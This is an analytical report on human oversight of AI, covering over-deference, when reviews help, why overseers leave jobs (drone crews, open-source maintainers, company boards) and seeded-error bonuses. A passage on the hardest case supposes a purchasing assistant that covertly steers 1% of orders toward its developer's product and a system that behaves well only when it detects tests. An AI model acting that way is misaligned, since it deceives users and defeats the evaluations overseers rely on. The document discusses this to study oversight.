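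In Poland, overseers deferred to an algorithm for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment service used it to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because overrides drew attention from higher up. Advisers therefore had good reason to accept the algorithm's choice even when they disagreed with it.

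People can also correct an AI badly because they know it is an AI. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this in an experiment (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Education experts graded the same student work and saw the same recommended grades. The researchers told some that the recommendations came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader. According to Parker's *Humans Monitoring AI* (2026), a measure of unfairness in grading was 22% larger among those who believed they were supervising an AI.

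Since the recommendations were identical, at least one group must have corrected them too much or too little. Parker suggests hiding the source until the expert has made a judgement. This would remove the effect of the label, but the expert may need to know the source, since an AI and a human grader can make different kinds of mistakes.

### Which reviews should end

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study got 74% of their decisions right with an AI that was right 85% of the time. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) concludes of the recruiters that "we should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this". Collins doubts the study's better-known comparison between the good and bad AI, partly because the two systems' descriptions differed in wording as well as stated accuracy. But the case for removing the recruiters doesn't depend on that comparison.

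When answers are yes or no and all errors are equally serious, a review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it creates. In the earlier notation, pq must be larger than (1 − p)f. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. A review that fails this test even with motivated and well-trained overseers makes the work worse, costs money, and gives customers and regulators a false sense of security.

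An employer who ends such a review removes overseers who may have been willing to stay, so human oversight can shrink without anyone quitting. Anthropic did much the same with most approval prompts.

One objection is that accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each error does. In the first example, the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers and the person makes 1,000. If one of the AI's errors does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, and all of the person's errors are ordinary, the AI does more harm in total despite being more accurate. Testing may not reveal such errors. Even if a system made no catastrophic errors in 304 cases, its true rate of catastrophic errors could still be almost 1%.

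Supporters of ending the review can reply that people make catastrophic mistakes too, and that a reviewer prevents a disaster only by noticing it. The experiments on attention showed that people are bad at noticing something rare in a long run of harmless items. It may be more effective to require separate approval for the few actions that could do irreversible harm. This is a good reply when someone can list those actions in advance. It is weaker for a new system whose worst failures nobody has seen yet. An employer has reason to keep a broader review of such a system for a while, provided the reviewers can recognise a disaster when they see one.

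Accuracy also requires a correct answer, and some decisions don't have one. VioGén may estimate the risk of violence well, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies restricting a suspect's freedom. Being worse at predicting violence doesn't make a person worse at weighing safety against liberty. Agarwal and colleagues note that the statements in their study were politically neutral, and they treat politically charged ones as a separate problem.

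But this doesn't require an officer to review every score. A legislature or police authority could set the threshold openly and apply it to everyone, while individual officers might apply their own values without telling anyone. The experiment with the education experts gives some reason to worry about that, since a label alone changed how they graded. General rules still can't anticipate every case, so people affected by a decision need some way to ask for an exception. A few well-trained people could hear these appeals without approving every decision beforehand.

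People harmed by a decision reasonably want someone to explain it and answer for it, and an accurate system can't do that in the way an official can. Keeping a human reviewer doesn't solve this if the reviewer had no realistic chance of finding the error. Such a reviewer is a scapegoat, as the Polish advisers could easily have become. The organisation that chose the system and decided how to use it had more control over the result. It can accept responsibility without a reviewer, as long as it keeps records good enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened.

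The hardest case is a system whose aims differ from its users'. The calculations above assume that a 99% accurate system is about as reliable on the next question as it was on previous ones. Suppose a purchasing assistant gives sound advice on 99% of orders but recommends its developer's product on the other 1%, where a rival's is better. A buyer who disagrees with it on one of those orders is almost certainly right, even though the assistant's overall record favours deferring. A more capable system might also detect tests and behave well only during them. Its measured accuracy would be poor evidence of how it behaves when its aims conflict with its users'.

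This is a strong reason not to infer trustworthiness from accuracy alone. It is a weaker reason to have a person review every answer, because a system much better than its overseer at the task may also be better at making a bad answer look good. The buyer could notice the assistant's bias by looking at all the orders together, even if no single order revealed it. Someone who can't judge the answers can still limit the money and machinery the system controls, and can switch it off.

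## Whether people leave oversight jobs

Employers who keep human review need people willing to do it. If overseers leave because AI outperforms them, departures should rise as the AI's lead grows, once researchers account for pay, workload and other causes. Unhappy overseers and unfilled posts don't show that AI's lead is driving people away, since both are common in jobs where no machine outperforms anyone.

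A researcher would also need to record whether people leave their employer, oversight work, or both. Ordinary turnover figures include a reviewer who takes the same work at a better-paying firm, but not one who gives up oversight by moving to their firm's sales department. Company directors are easier to track because their departures are often public.

To test convincingly whether a stronger system makes people leave oversight, an employer would give it to one group of overseers, leave a similar group with the old system, and count how many in each group leave oversight over the next year. The employer would have to keep the number of outputs each person checks constant, because a stronger system often produces more work to check, and people might leave because of the extra work. If 20% of overseers normally leave in a year and the stronger system raises this to 25%, the test would need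 about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The available evidence consists of surveys, staffing records and complaints, all of which fall well short of such a test.

### "Brain fry" and the intention to quit

The most direct evidence on quitting comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, uses "brain fry" to mean the mental fatigue that heavy use or constant monitoring of AI can cause. Of the AI users, 14% said they had at some point experienced fatigue "from excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Of the workers who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those who didn't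 report it (Rogelberg, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, 2026).

The survey also found that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

These results don't show that oversight makes people want to quit. The question about brain fry also covers heavy use of AI, so someone who writes prompts all day could answer yes without checking much, and the 34% is not a figure for overseers alone. Even if oversight is correlated with fatigue, and fatigue with wanting to leave, overseers may be no more likely to want to leave than other people. For example, employers might give oversight mostly to senior staff who are well paid and attached to the firm.

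The difference of nine percentage points is also uncertain. Even if all 1,488 respondents used AI, only about 208 reported brain fry, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. And if brain fry caused the whole difference, eliminating it would reduce the share of AI users who intend to leave only from about 26% to 25%, because most AI users don't have it.

The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the strain or the wish to leave came first. A worker who already wants to leave may find every task more tiring. Staff cuts may leave the remaining workers with more AI tools to manage and also prompt them to look for other jobs. Following the same people for a year would show whether the strain came before the resignation, though a bad employer could still cause both. It would also show how many actually left, which matters because people often intend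 to quit and then stay.

The strain workers described sounds more like overload than like being outclassed. Julie Bedard of BCG told Fortune that people felt "there were too many decisions to make", and workers rated their own productivity lower when they used four or more AI tools. Overseeing a mediocre system can also involve too many decisions, and may involve more of them than overseeing a better one.

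Anecdotes also suggest that some people do leave. In *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article by an adviser to BCG, the survey's co-author Gabriella Rosen Kellerman says she has "heard about a lot of turnover" among heavy AI users. The article also cites research by Kelly Monahan at the freelance marketplace Upwork, which found that top AI users were twice as likely to quit. But heavy users are also the people other firms most want to hire, and Kellerman's clients ask her how to retain their "top AI talent". Many of those who leave may be moving to other jobs supervising AI.

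The newsletter's writer instead took a break when overloaded. Around two in the afternoon, after a day of AI-assisted research, the writer noticed that they were skimming the answers and missing mistakes they would have caught an hour earlier, so they shut the laptop and went for a run. One reader commented that an autonomous agent had produced 3,000 tasks in a few months and that every meaningful one needed the reader's approval. The reader built a system that slows the agent down to match the reader's capacity. An employee with a queue to clear may not be free to take a break or slow the flow of work.

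### Drone crews

Among monitoring jobs with staffing problems, the best documented is that of the US Air Force's drone crews. A pilot flies the aircraft, usually an MQ-9 Reaper, from a base in the United States while a sensor operator controls its cameras. They may watch the same people for many hours, but they also fly the aircraft and use its weapons, and the drone doesn't outperform them at judging what they see. Their records can therefore help show whether people leave a job that involves prolonged watching, but not whether they leave because a machine outperforms them.

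The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), the Air Force had 908 drone pilots for 1,168 funded positions in August 2015, a shortfall of 22%. In September 2019, it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 positions, a shortfall of 20%. The shortfall of sensor operators grew from under 10% in fiscal year 2016 to 28% in September 2019.

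The number of pilots grew by 45% in four years, but the Air Force remained about a fifth short because it kept adding positions. It flew 33 round-the-clock combat patrols in 2008 and 60 in 2015. A shortage like this can arise even if nobody resigns. Recruitment also missed its targets from 2015 to 2019, by an average of 5% for pilots and 12% for sensor operators.

Air Combat Command officials told GAO that, for planning, they assume about 30% of drone pilots will need replacing each year. That figure probably includes many people who didn't quit the Air Force. Pilots trained only for drones owe six years of service after their initial training. If all of them left as soon as the six years ended, the Air Force would have to replace about 17% of them a year. Other pilots, who made up 42% of drone pilots in 2013 and 17% in 2018, were on temporary tours and expected to return to crewed aircraft.

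Bonuses and re-enlistment are better evidence of who wanted to stay. From 2017, pilots who had finished their initial commitment could get up to $35,000 a year for extending their service. Sensor operators are enlisted, so they decide at the end of each term whether to sign up again.

| Share who took the bonus or re-enlisted, by fiscal year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who had flown crewed aircraft (bonus) | 55% | 66% | 71% | 75% |
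| Pilots trained only for drones (bonus) | 47% | 63% | 55% | 53% |
| Sensor operators, first term (re-enlisted) | 44% | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| Sensor operators, second term (re-enlisted) | 54% | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Sensor operators, later terms (re-enlisted) | 74% | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The 2019 figures for sensor operators run only to May. Pilots can refuse the bonus and still stay, so the first two rows probably understate retention. Former pilots of crewed aircraft were more willing to commit to staying, though they might be expected to find drones duller. They may have been closer to a pension, or those who disliked drones may have already gone back to crewed aircraft.

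Re-enlistment among first-term sensor operators rose by 22 percentage points in two years, too much to be explained by chance. The Air Force had introduced special pay for them in November 2017 and re-enlistment bonuses in October 2018. GAO had no comparison group, so other factors may have contributed. But the rise suggests that pay can greatly change retention even when the work stays much the same.

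Some of those who left seem to have kept doing the same work for private contractors. According to an Air Force document, contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year, and a senior leader at one base said contractors paid two to four times as much as the Air Force. In GAO's focus groups, the senior sensor operators said the bonuses were too small to affect their decisions. The table is consistent with this, since re-enlistment in later terms hardly changed after 2017, though at 83% it had little room to rise.

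### Boredom, shift work, combat and careers

GAO's focus groups included 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. In 13 of the 14 groups, participants said shift work had harmed their family or social life. Their shifts changed every five to eight weeks, although specialists at one base said the body needs three or four months on the same shift to adjust. People in 12 groups had trouble getting enough sleep. One participant said colleagues on night shifts slept three or four hours and then flew combat missions for eight to twelve hours.

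Participants in 13 groups also said that seeing or causing violence affected them psychologically. One explained that a fighter pilot drops a bomb and flies away, while a drone crew may stay for 20 hours and see body parts on the ground. In 10 groups, people said that some crew members hadn't understood at first that the job would involve killing. Crews did this work while living at home, and GAO's *Air Force* reported in 2014 that pilots thought the combination hurt their morale.

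People also left for career reasons. Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had hundreds of drone pilots but only one wing commander, so few could expect to lead. In exit interviews, people said they had wanted deployments, exercises and other chances to develop. Leaders at one base said that crews who needed a rest from constant combat either moved to the Air National Guard or left the service.

There is little sign that boredom drove the departures, though it is the complaint most likely to apply to someone watching a reliable AI. GAO lists five common sources of stress from a 2011 Air Force study of drone operators: long hours with too few staff, changing shifts, unpopular locations, poor base facilities and badly designed workstations. Crews may well have been bored too, and boredom makes a long shift worse. But someone who reviews an AI's loan decisions in an office from nine to five has few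 of the crews' most common problems.

The Air Force created a separate career for drone pilots in 2010, having previously relied entirely on pilots from crewed aircraft. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) compares promotions before and after the new pilots became numerous. From 2006 to 2012, drone pilots had the lowest promotion rate of any pilot group in five of seven rounds for major and seven of eight for lieutenant colonel. By 2014, 94% of eligible drone pilots became majors, the same share as for fighter and bomber pilots. In 2017, 75% of those eligible became lieutenant colonels, compared with 72–83% in the other groups. Promotion to colonel still lagged in 2016, when one drone pilot out of a group of only five was promoted, compared with more than half of the other pilots.

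Air Force officials explained the earlier promotion rates by saying that commanders had generally met the demand for drone pilots by sending their less competitive people. The poor rates were therefore partly a result of who got the job, rather than what the job did to them. An employer who staffs AI oversight with whoever can be spared could produce the same pattern, and someone might mistake it for evidence that oversight harms careers.

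The separate career did not end the shortage, and pilots who entered through it were less likely to take the bonus. But by June 2024, the Air Force had carried out its plan to give crews regular time away from combat. Officials told GAO they had enough people to do so because of "reduced requirements and high retention". The job still involved watching screens for long periods, so monitoring does not inevitably drive people out. Pay, careers and workload all changed over the same years, so it is unclear which change did most to keep people.

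### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software offer a contrast because many complain that AI is too weak. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a program whose code anyone may read and try to improve, and much of this work is unpaid. AI has made it very easy for strangers to send in changes they haven't checked. In February 2026, maintainers of Godot, a tool for making video games, reported exhaustion and loss of morale from a surge of poor AI-generated submissions, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout*.

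Some open-source projects have responded to LLMs by refusing all outside contributions, according to *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, an April 2026 blog post by ezyang, a programmer who has long helped outsiders get changes into the machine-learning library PyTorch. The maintainers of those projects still work on the software but have left one oversight job, checking strangers' code. AI had not surpassed them at that job, so their refusals are not evidence that people abandon oversight when AI outperforms them.

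Better submissions would make the work less frustrating but might not reduce the workload. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 submissions a month, spends 15 minutes on each, for a total of 25 hours, and accepts ten. A better AI might produce 60 worth accepting, but hide the flaws in the rest so well that every submission takes 45 minutes to review, for a total of 75 hours. The maintainer would then accept twice as many submissions per hour of reading, but might still give up because the work takes three times as long.

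ezyang's post recommends giving each new contributor one chance, closing unwanted changes with a brief explanation, and sending anything puzzling back to its author instead of trying to work it out. If a change is sound in spirit and needs only mechanical fixes, the maintainer can take it over and let a coding agent finish it. This advice depends on telling good work from bad quickly, so it saves a lot of time when bad submissions are obvious but less when they look finished, as the code with silent defects did to most of the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested.

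Complaints from early 2026 can't show what maintainers do once submissions are good. To find out, a researcher could follow the same projects as the submitted code improves and compare months in which each maintainer had about the same amount to review. If more maintainers left in the months with better code, that would be evidence that a capability gap leads people to leave.

### Young mathematicians

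In mathematics, AI has recently overtaken people at work they spent years learning to do. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they may have become more pessimistic since.

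This is closer to people leaving because AI outperforms them than anything in the drone records. But these people do research, and few of them have a job checking an AI's proofs. Their "chance of staying" depends on whether universities will hire them as well as on whether they still want the career. Some who expect to leave may also end up staying.

The survey is more relevant to who will be able to oversee AI later. Someone has to check that a formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask, and people learn to do that by doing mathematics. If many promising students choose another career, universities could have trouble filling these posts in ten years even if nobody resigns.

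### Growth in supervisory work

At Anthropic, which has reorganised much of its work around AI agents, employees are doing more supervision. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "meta-work" for building tools that make agents' work visible and for monitoring the agents. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22% (reported from the study by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). By August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

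Some employees moved into this work because AI took over their old tasks. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. After the team started using AI for the writing in spring 2026, it switched to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its performance. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. The company also reassigned people whose jobs it thought were at risk, so not all of these moves were voluntary.

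These figures measure how much supervising people do, not how many would rather not do it. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it sells the agents its staff supervise. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Under that pressure, people could end up supervising more even if they disliked it, at least until they found other jobs.

People can supervise more without checking more of the output. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can do, and agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If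 it doesn't, the waiting does little harm, and hurrying people to end it could make them check less carefully.

Elsewhere, employers appear to be changing roles and hiring fewer people rather than losing existing staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This suggests that they still spend substantial time directing agents, but the average covers only current users and leaves out everyone who stopped.

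Reduced hiring at Anthropic has affected juniors most. Their share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise. This makes sense for a company that needs supervisors immediately, but people usually acquire judgement about code by writing it. A firm that hires few beginners may later have too few experienced candidates to check its agents, even if few of its existing supervisors resign.

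### Motivation and meaning

Supervising AI can make a job better or worse. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people, and found both hope and concern about how their work was changing. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study by Berkeley researchers, which found that AI tools increased workload and burnout at a 200-person technology firm.

In the BCG survey, according to *AI Brain Fry*, people who used AI to eliminate repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. People who felt that AI had made them accountable for more reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who found it liberating, and workers whose managers answered their questions about AI reported 15% less mental fatigue. Like the results on quitting, these are correlations at a single point in time, and a good manager probably reduces fatigue in other ways too. Still, they suggest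 that the same tool can be a relief or a burden depending on how much extra work comes with it.

None of these comparisons measures how people feel about supervising a system that outperforms them. Their reaction probably depends on what they valued about the work. A programmer who enjoys solving problems loses the best part of the job when an agent solves them, while one who mainly wants a finished product may be delighted.

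Seeing their work make a difference may help keep people in a hard monitoring job. In 12 of GAO's 14 focus groups with drone crews, participants said they valued being able to affect missions at the front every day, even though nearly all of the groups also complained about sleep and family life. An overseer of a very strong AI may lack that satisfaction. In the invented example from the beginning, a better system cut the overseer's corrections from 80 per 1,000 outputs to 4, and a person who almost never changes the result may reasonably wonder whether they are needed. Theories of job design treat a visible effect on other people as a source of motivation, so a capability gap could plausibly cause resignations this way. An employer could test this by recording how many corrections each overseer makes and checking whether those whose numbers fall leave sooner than colleagues with the same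 pay and workload.

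## What company boards show about engagement and departure

Few employers publish records of how hard their overseers work or when they leave, but US public companies must name their directors every year and report any who missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings. Researchers can therefore look for disengagement and departure in the same people. Boards also resemble AI oversight in one respect, because directors have long supervised executives who know the business better than they do.

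### What a board can and can't oversee

A board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the strategy and large acquisitions, and reads the accounts, but it can't follow the thousands of smaller decisions made below it. Most directors of large US companies are independent, meaning they don't work for the firm and have no close tie to its management. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) points out that they serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on what management tells them. The board therefore judges executives largely on papers that the executives write.

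Making a board more independent doesn't necessarily help with this. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* suggests that independent directors may be more willing to question managers but have fewer chances to do so if they spend their time on committees that managers don't attend.

Like Bainbridge's operators, directors mostly judge whether the results look acceptable. But they usually lack information and time more than ability. Many are executives elsewhere and could understand most of the business if they worked there full-time.

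### Surveys about AI in the boardroom

If directors were abandoning the oversight of AI, the subject should be disappearing from their agendas. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, asked about this in its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) and covered AI's effect on the workforce in its *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026). *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports a worldwide survey that Protiviti, a consulting firm, ran with BoardProspects, a marketplace for recruiting directors. The accounting and consulting firm PwC asked directors which skills their boards lacked in its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026).

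| Survey | Respondents | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | More than 200 US public-company directors | July 2025 | More than 62% set aside time for the full board to discuss AI |
| Protiviti and BoardProspects | 772 directors and senior executives worldwide | March 2026 | 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting |
| NACD | 192 people, of whom 92% were independent directors | July 2026 | Fewer than half of boards have reviewed how AI and related changes will affect their talent strategy |
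| PwC | About 600 US public-company directors | September 2026 | 71% say their board needs to strengthen its AI skills |

NACD describes the 62% as a significant increase, which counts against the idea that boards are simply giving up on AI. The 62% is compatible with Protiviti's 26%, since a board that discusses AI only once a year would count towards NACD's figure but not Protiviti's.

But time on the agenda doesn't measure scrutiny. A board could spend an hour every quarter watching managers present their AI successes and never ask how often the systems fail. Measuring scrutiny would require knowing whether directors noticed problems in what they heard, and none of these results shows that.

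The 71% also needs careful interpretation. PwC asked directors to choose up to three skills that the board as a whole needed to strengthen. AI got more than twice as many votes as any other skill, but a director could choose it and still think the board was coping. PwC also asked how the board could challenge management more effectively on strategy. It reports that 81% of directors think their boards can challenge management more effectively, but asking how, rather than whether, makes that answer likely.

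Most of these organisations benefit when boards worry about AI. PwC and Protiviti sell consulting, BoardProspects helps companies find directors, and NACD sells membership and research. Protiviti reports that AI is on every board agenda at 63% of organisations with high returns from AI, compared with 13% of those with low returns, and suggests that regular board oversight distinguishes the leaders. But the reason could just as well be that successful AI projects give boards more to discuss.

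In both 2025 and 2026, 55% of directors told PwC that at least one colleague on their board should be replaced. The most common reason in 2025 was that the colleague didn't contribute meaningfully to discussions, according to Morrison (2025), in *PwC's Annual Survey*. A figure this high could arise even if few directors were disengaged. If one director in ten deserved replacing, 57% of directors on nine-member boards would have at least one such colleague.

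Boards seem to know that they lack expertise without giving much priority to gaining it. Among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, the share who cited insufficient expertise rose from 21% to 39% in a year. Yet only 27% of directors say specialised expertise, such as knowledge of AI, is very important in choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey run with The Conference Board, 41% of executives rated the board that supervises them excellent or good, up from 29% in 2021, though some may prefer a board that asks few questions. Forty-seven percent told PwC that their board had directors who sit on too many other boards.

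### Which seats get the effort

Directors who sit on several boards have to divide their time among them. *Independent director incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2014) found that directors put more effort into their more prestigious seats. The study ranked each director's seats by the companies' market value, because larger firms bring more visibility, higher pay and more invitations to join other boards.

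Masulis and Mobbs used records of 17,525 independent directors at large and medium-sized US companies from 1997 to 2006. Directors missed more than a quarter of the meetings in 3.08% of years at their lowest-ranked company and 2.13% at their highest-ranked one. After adjusting for company size and other differences, they estimated that a director was a third less likely to miss that many meetings in a high-ranked seat than in a low-ranked one.

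Large companies might be more interesting to oversee. To rule this out, Masulis and Mobbs looked for seats that rose in a director's ranking because a different company shrank. If a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and A's share price collapses, B becomes the more prestigious seat although nothing has changed there. In 319 such cases, the director's attendance at B improved compared with that of B's other independent directors.

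This is good evidence that the ranking itself matters, but it doesn't show why. A company that shrinks by selling a division may need less oversight, which frees time for B. Masulis and Mobbs reply that if such events take up more of a director's time, they would make the effect harder to find. That is convincing for a company in crisis, but less so for one that has become smaller and simpler. Market value also reflects pay and contacts as well as prestige. In the companies with data on directors' pay, the pattern remained after adjusting for pay, and directors were also absent less often where fees were higher.

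Attendance is a crude measure of engagement, because directors met the 75% attendance threshold in about 97% of years even in their lowest-ranked seats. It identifies directors who have almost stopped turning up, but not those who attend without having read the papers.

How boards treat failing chief executives is better evidence of scrutiny. When a company's stock performance fell from the top quarter to the bottom quarter, the chance that the board forced out the chief executive rose by 126% if an average proportion of independent directors ranked their seat on that board highly, and by 97% if none did. The evidence that the extra effort improves profits is weaker. In the ranking test, profitability rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to similar companies, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other company characteristics.

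Directors also missed more meetings at companies that investors valued highly relative to their assets. This fits the effort model, in which people check less when they expect to find fewer problems. But current profitability made no clear difference to attendance, so the support for the model is modest.

Wang and Verwijmeren later studied changes over time in how directors divide their attention among boards. They found strong evidence that distracted directors spend less time and energy on monitoring. More than one test therefore supports the general pattern, though the evidence that prestige matters comes mostly from a single test.

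### Directors who leave before bad news

The prestige of a board seat affects whether directors leave as well as how hard they work. Masulis and Mobbs found that when a company's share performance fell from the top quarter to the bottom quarter, directors' chance of leaving a low-prestige seat within a year rose from 10.5% to 13.1%. Their chance of leaving a high-prestige seat didn't change significantly.

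Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* that some directors leave before outsiders know that anything is wrong. They studied 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010. About 7.5% of independent directors left in a typical year, mostly because they had reached retirement age. The researchers estimated each director's chance of staying another year from the director's age, other jobs and committee work, and in one version the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise if that chance was above 75%. About 30% of the 7,154 departures were surprises.

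They then checked whether the company had a bad event in the following 12 months, meaning an accounting restatement due to irregularities, a lawsuit alleging securities fraud, an acquisition that investors received badly, or an extreme fall in the share price. On average, companies had at least one of these in 18.8% of years. A surprise departure raised the chance by 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points, while an expected departure made no difference. A surprise departure is a weak warning, since nearly four in five are followed by a year with no such event.

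Directors may leave because they see trouble coming and want to protect their reputation or avoid the extra work, or the company may get into trouble because it has lost a good director. To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 124 director deaths, which have nothing to do with foreseeing a scandal. They found no significant increase in bad events after the deaths and concluded that foresight is the better explanation.

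With a base rate of 18.8%, chance alone could move the share of bad years among 124 companies by about seven percentage points either way, so this test could easily have missed an effect of three points. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also cite a study of 108 directors who died suddenly. Share prices fell on average after the deaths, mainly when the director had been particularly important to the board.

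Alternatively, managers may push out directors who ask awkward questions. That would also produce surprise departures followed by bad news, but the directors would be leaving because they had done their job. Companies' announcements don't show which explanation is right, because directors generally don't disclose their real reasons for leaving, according to another study the paper cites. In a 2009 survey by *Corporate Board Member* magazine and PwC, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to resign mentioned concerns about personal liability and reputation.

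The same records suggest that directors sometimes disengage before they leave. Among directors who left, 3.9% had missed more than a quarter of meetings in their last year, compared with 1.6% of those who stayed. After adjustment for age and other factors, directors with poor attendance were more than twice as likely to leave the following year. But illness or a demanding new job could cause both poor attendance and departure, and about 96% of those who left had no attendance problem.

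None of these findings shows that directors resign because managers know more than they do. If foresight explains the surprise departures, those directors understood enough to see trouble before investors did, and expecting to share the blame gave them a reason to leave that had little to do with their ability.

### AI summaries of board papers

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes how directors now use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and prepare challenges to management. According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier, though chance could explain the increase.

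Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI for board meetings. For *Board use of AI* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed the company secretaries and lawyers who support boards at 92 public companies. Of those who answered, 71% were unsure whether directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months. About half said their company had no AI policy for its board, and only 8% said the company expected anyone to check the AI's output for accuracy.

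An AI summary can help each director notice problems and still make the board as a whole worse at it. Suppose a board has nine members, and each has time to read 60% of the papers. If they choose their pages independently, the chance that all nine miss a warning on a single page is about 1 in 3,800. If they all read the same AI summary instead, and it includes such a warning 70% of the time, each director is more likely to see the warning, but the whole board misses it in 30% of meetings. If they read the summary as well as their 60% of the papers, each director misses the warning only 12% of the time, and the whole board almost never misses it.

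Real directors' reading overlaps more than in the example. They probably all read the first few pages and skip the same appendices, so the board's original chance of missing the warning is higher. If directors used different AI tools, their summaries would also omit different things. But a board's advantage over a single overseer comes largely from having several people look at the same material, and a shared summary removes much of that advantage.

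Australia's Federal Court raised a similar concern in *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 case about the board of the casino company Star Entertainment. According to Neely's *AI in the boardroom* (2026), the court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through their board papers. It objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy, and said technology can't displace judgement. The court did not hold that a board is liable for using a summary tool.

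Jørgensen is more hopeful and argues that AI can narrow the information gap between boards and executives. An AI tool that could search customer complaints or sales records directly might do that, if the board could get access to them. A summary of management's papers won't, because it can't contain anything management left out. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells services to boards, but the argument makes sense for tools that search the records directly.

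Jørgensen also asks whether courts and investors will start to blame directors for risks that an AI could have found. If they do, serving on a board may feel riskier, and fewer people may want to do it. Better AI could then reduce the supply of overseers even if directors used it well, though all of this is speculation so far.

### What carries over to people who check AI

The attendance and departure data end in 2006 and 2010, long before boards had to supervise capable AI. They show how people behave under a lasting gap in knowledge, but not how they behave as a gap in ability grows. The best evidence on the size of the gap is a 2010 study by Duchin and others, which Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite. When US rule changes in the early 2000s forced some companies to add outside directors, performance fell at those where outsiders found it hard to get information. This suggests oversight works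 less well when overseers know less, but it doesn't show whether they tried less hard.

Directors also make a few large decisions, while most people who check AI approve hundreds of small ones, so the research on rare signals applies less directly to directors. Their names are public, and many can give up a seat without losing their main income. A reviewer who depends on the job for income has more reason to stay in it and stop checking. More time and better information could help a director a great deal, but may do little for a reviewer who is less capable than the system.

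The way directors divide their effort probably carries over better to AI oversight. Someone who checks the work of five AI systems also has limited time, and will probably spend most of it on the one whose failures their manager would notice. Average checking time across the five could then look adequate while one of them gets almost no attention.

Blame may also give AI overseers a reason to leave, and a capability gap could make that reason stronger. In the invented example from the beginning, a better system let through only a fifth fewer errors, while the overseer's corrections almost disappeared. An overseer blamed for every missed error would face almost as much blame as before but could do much less to prevent it. They might reasonably resign even though the system's work has improved.

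## Paying for checking: seeded errors, bounties and liability

A bonus for accurate output gives reviewers less reason to check as the AI improves. Paying for the checking itself would be better, but employers usually can't see how hard a reviewer looked. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors in places that only the employer knows, and paying reviewers to find them.

### How seeded errors work

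The employer seeds each item with probability ρ. On a seeded item, the employer already knows the right answer and makes the AI's output wrong. The reviewer can't tell which items are seeded. The reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting a seeded error and nothing extra for correcting any other error.

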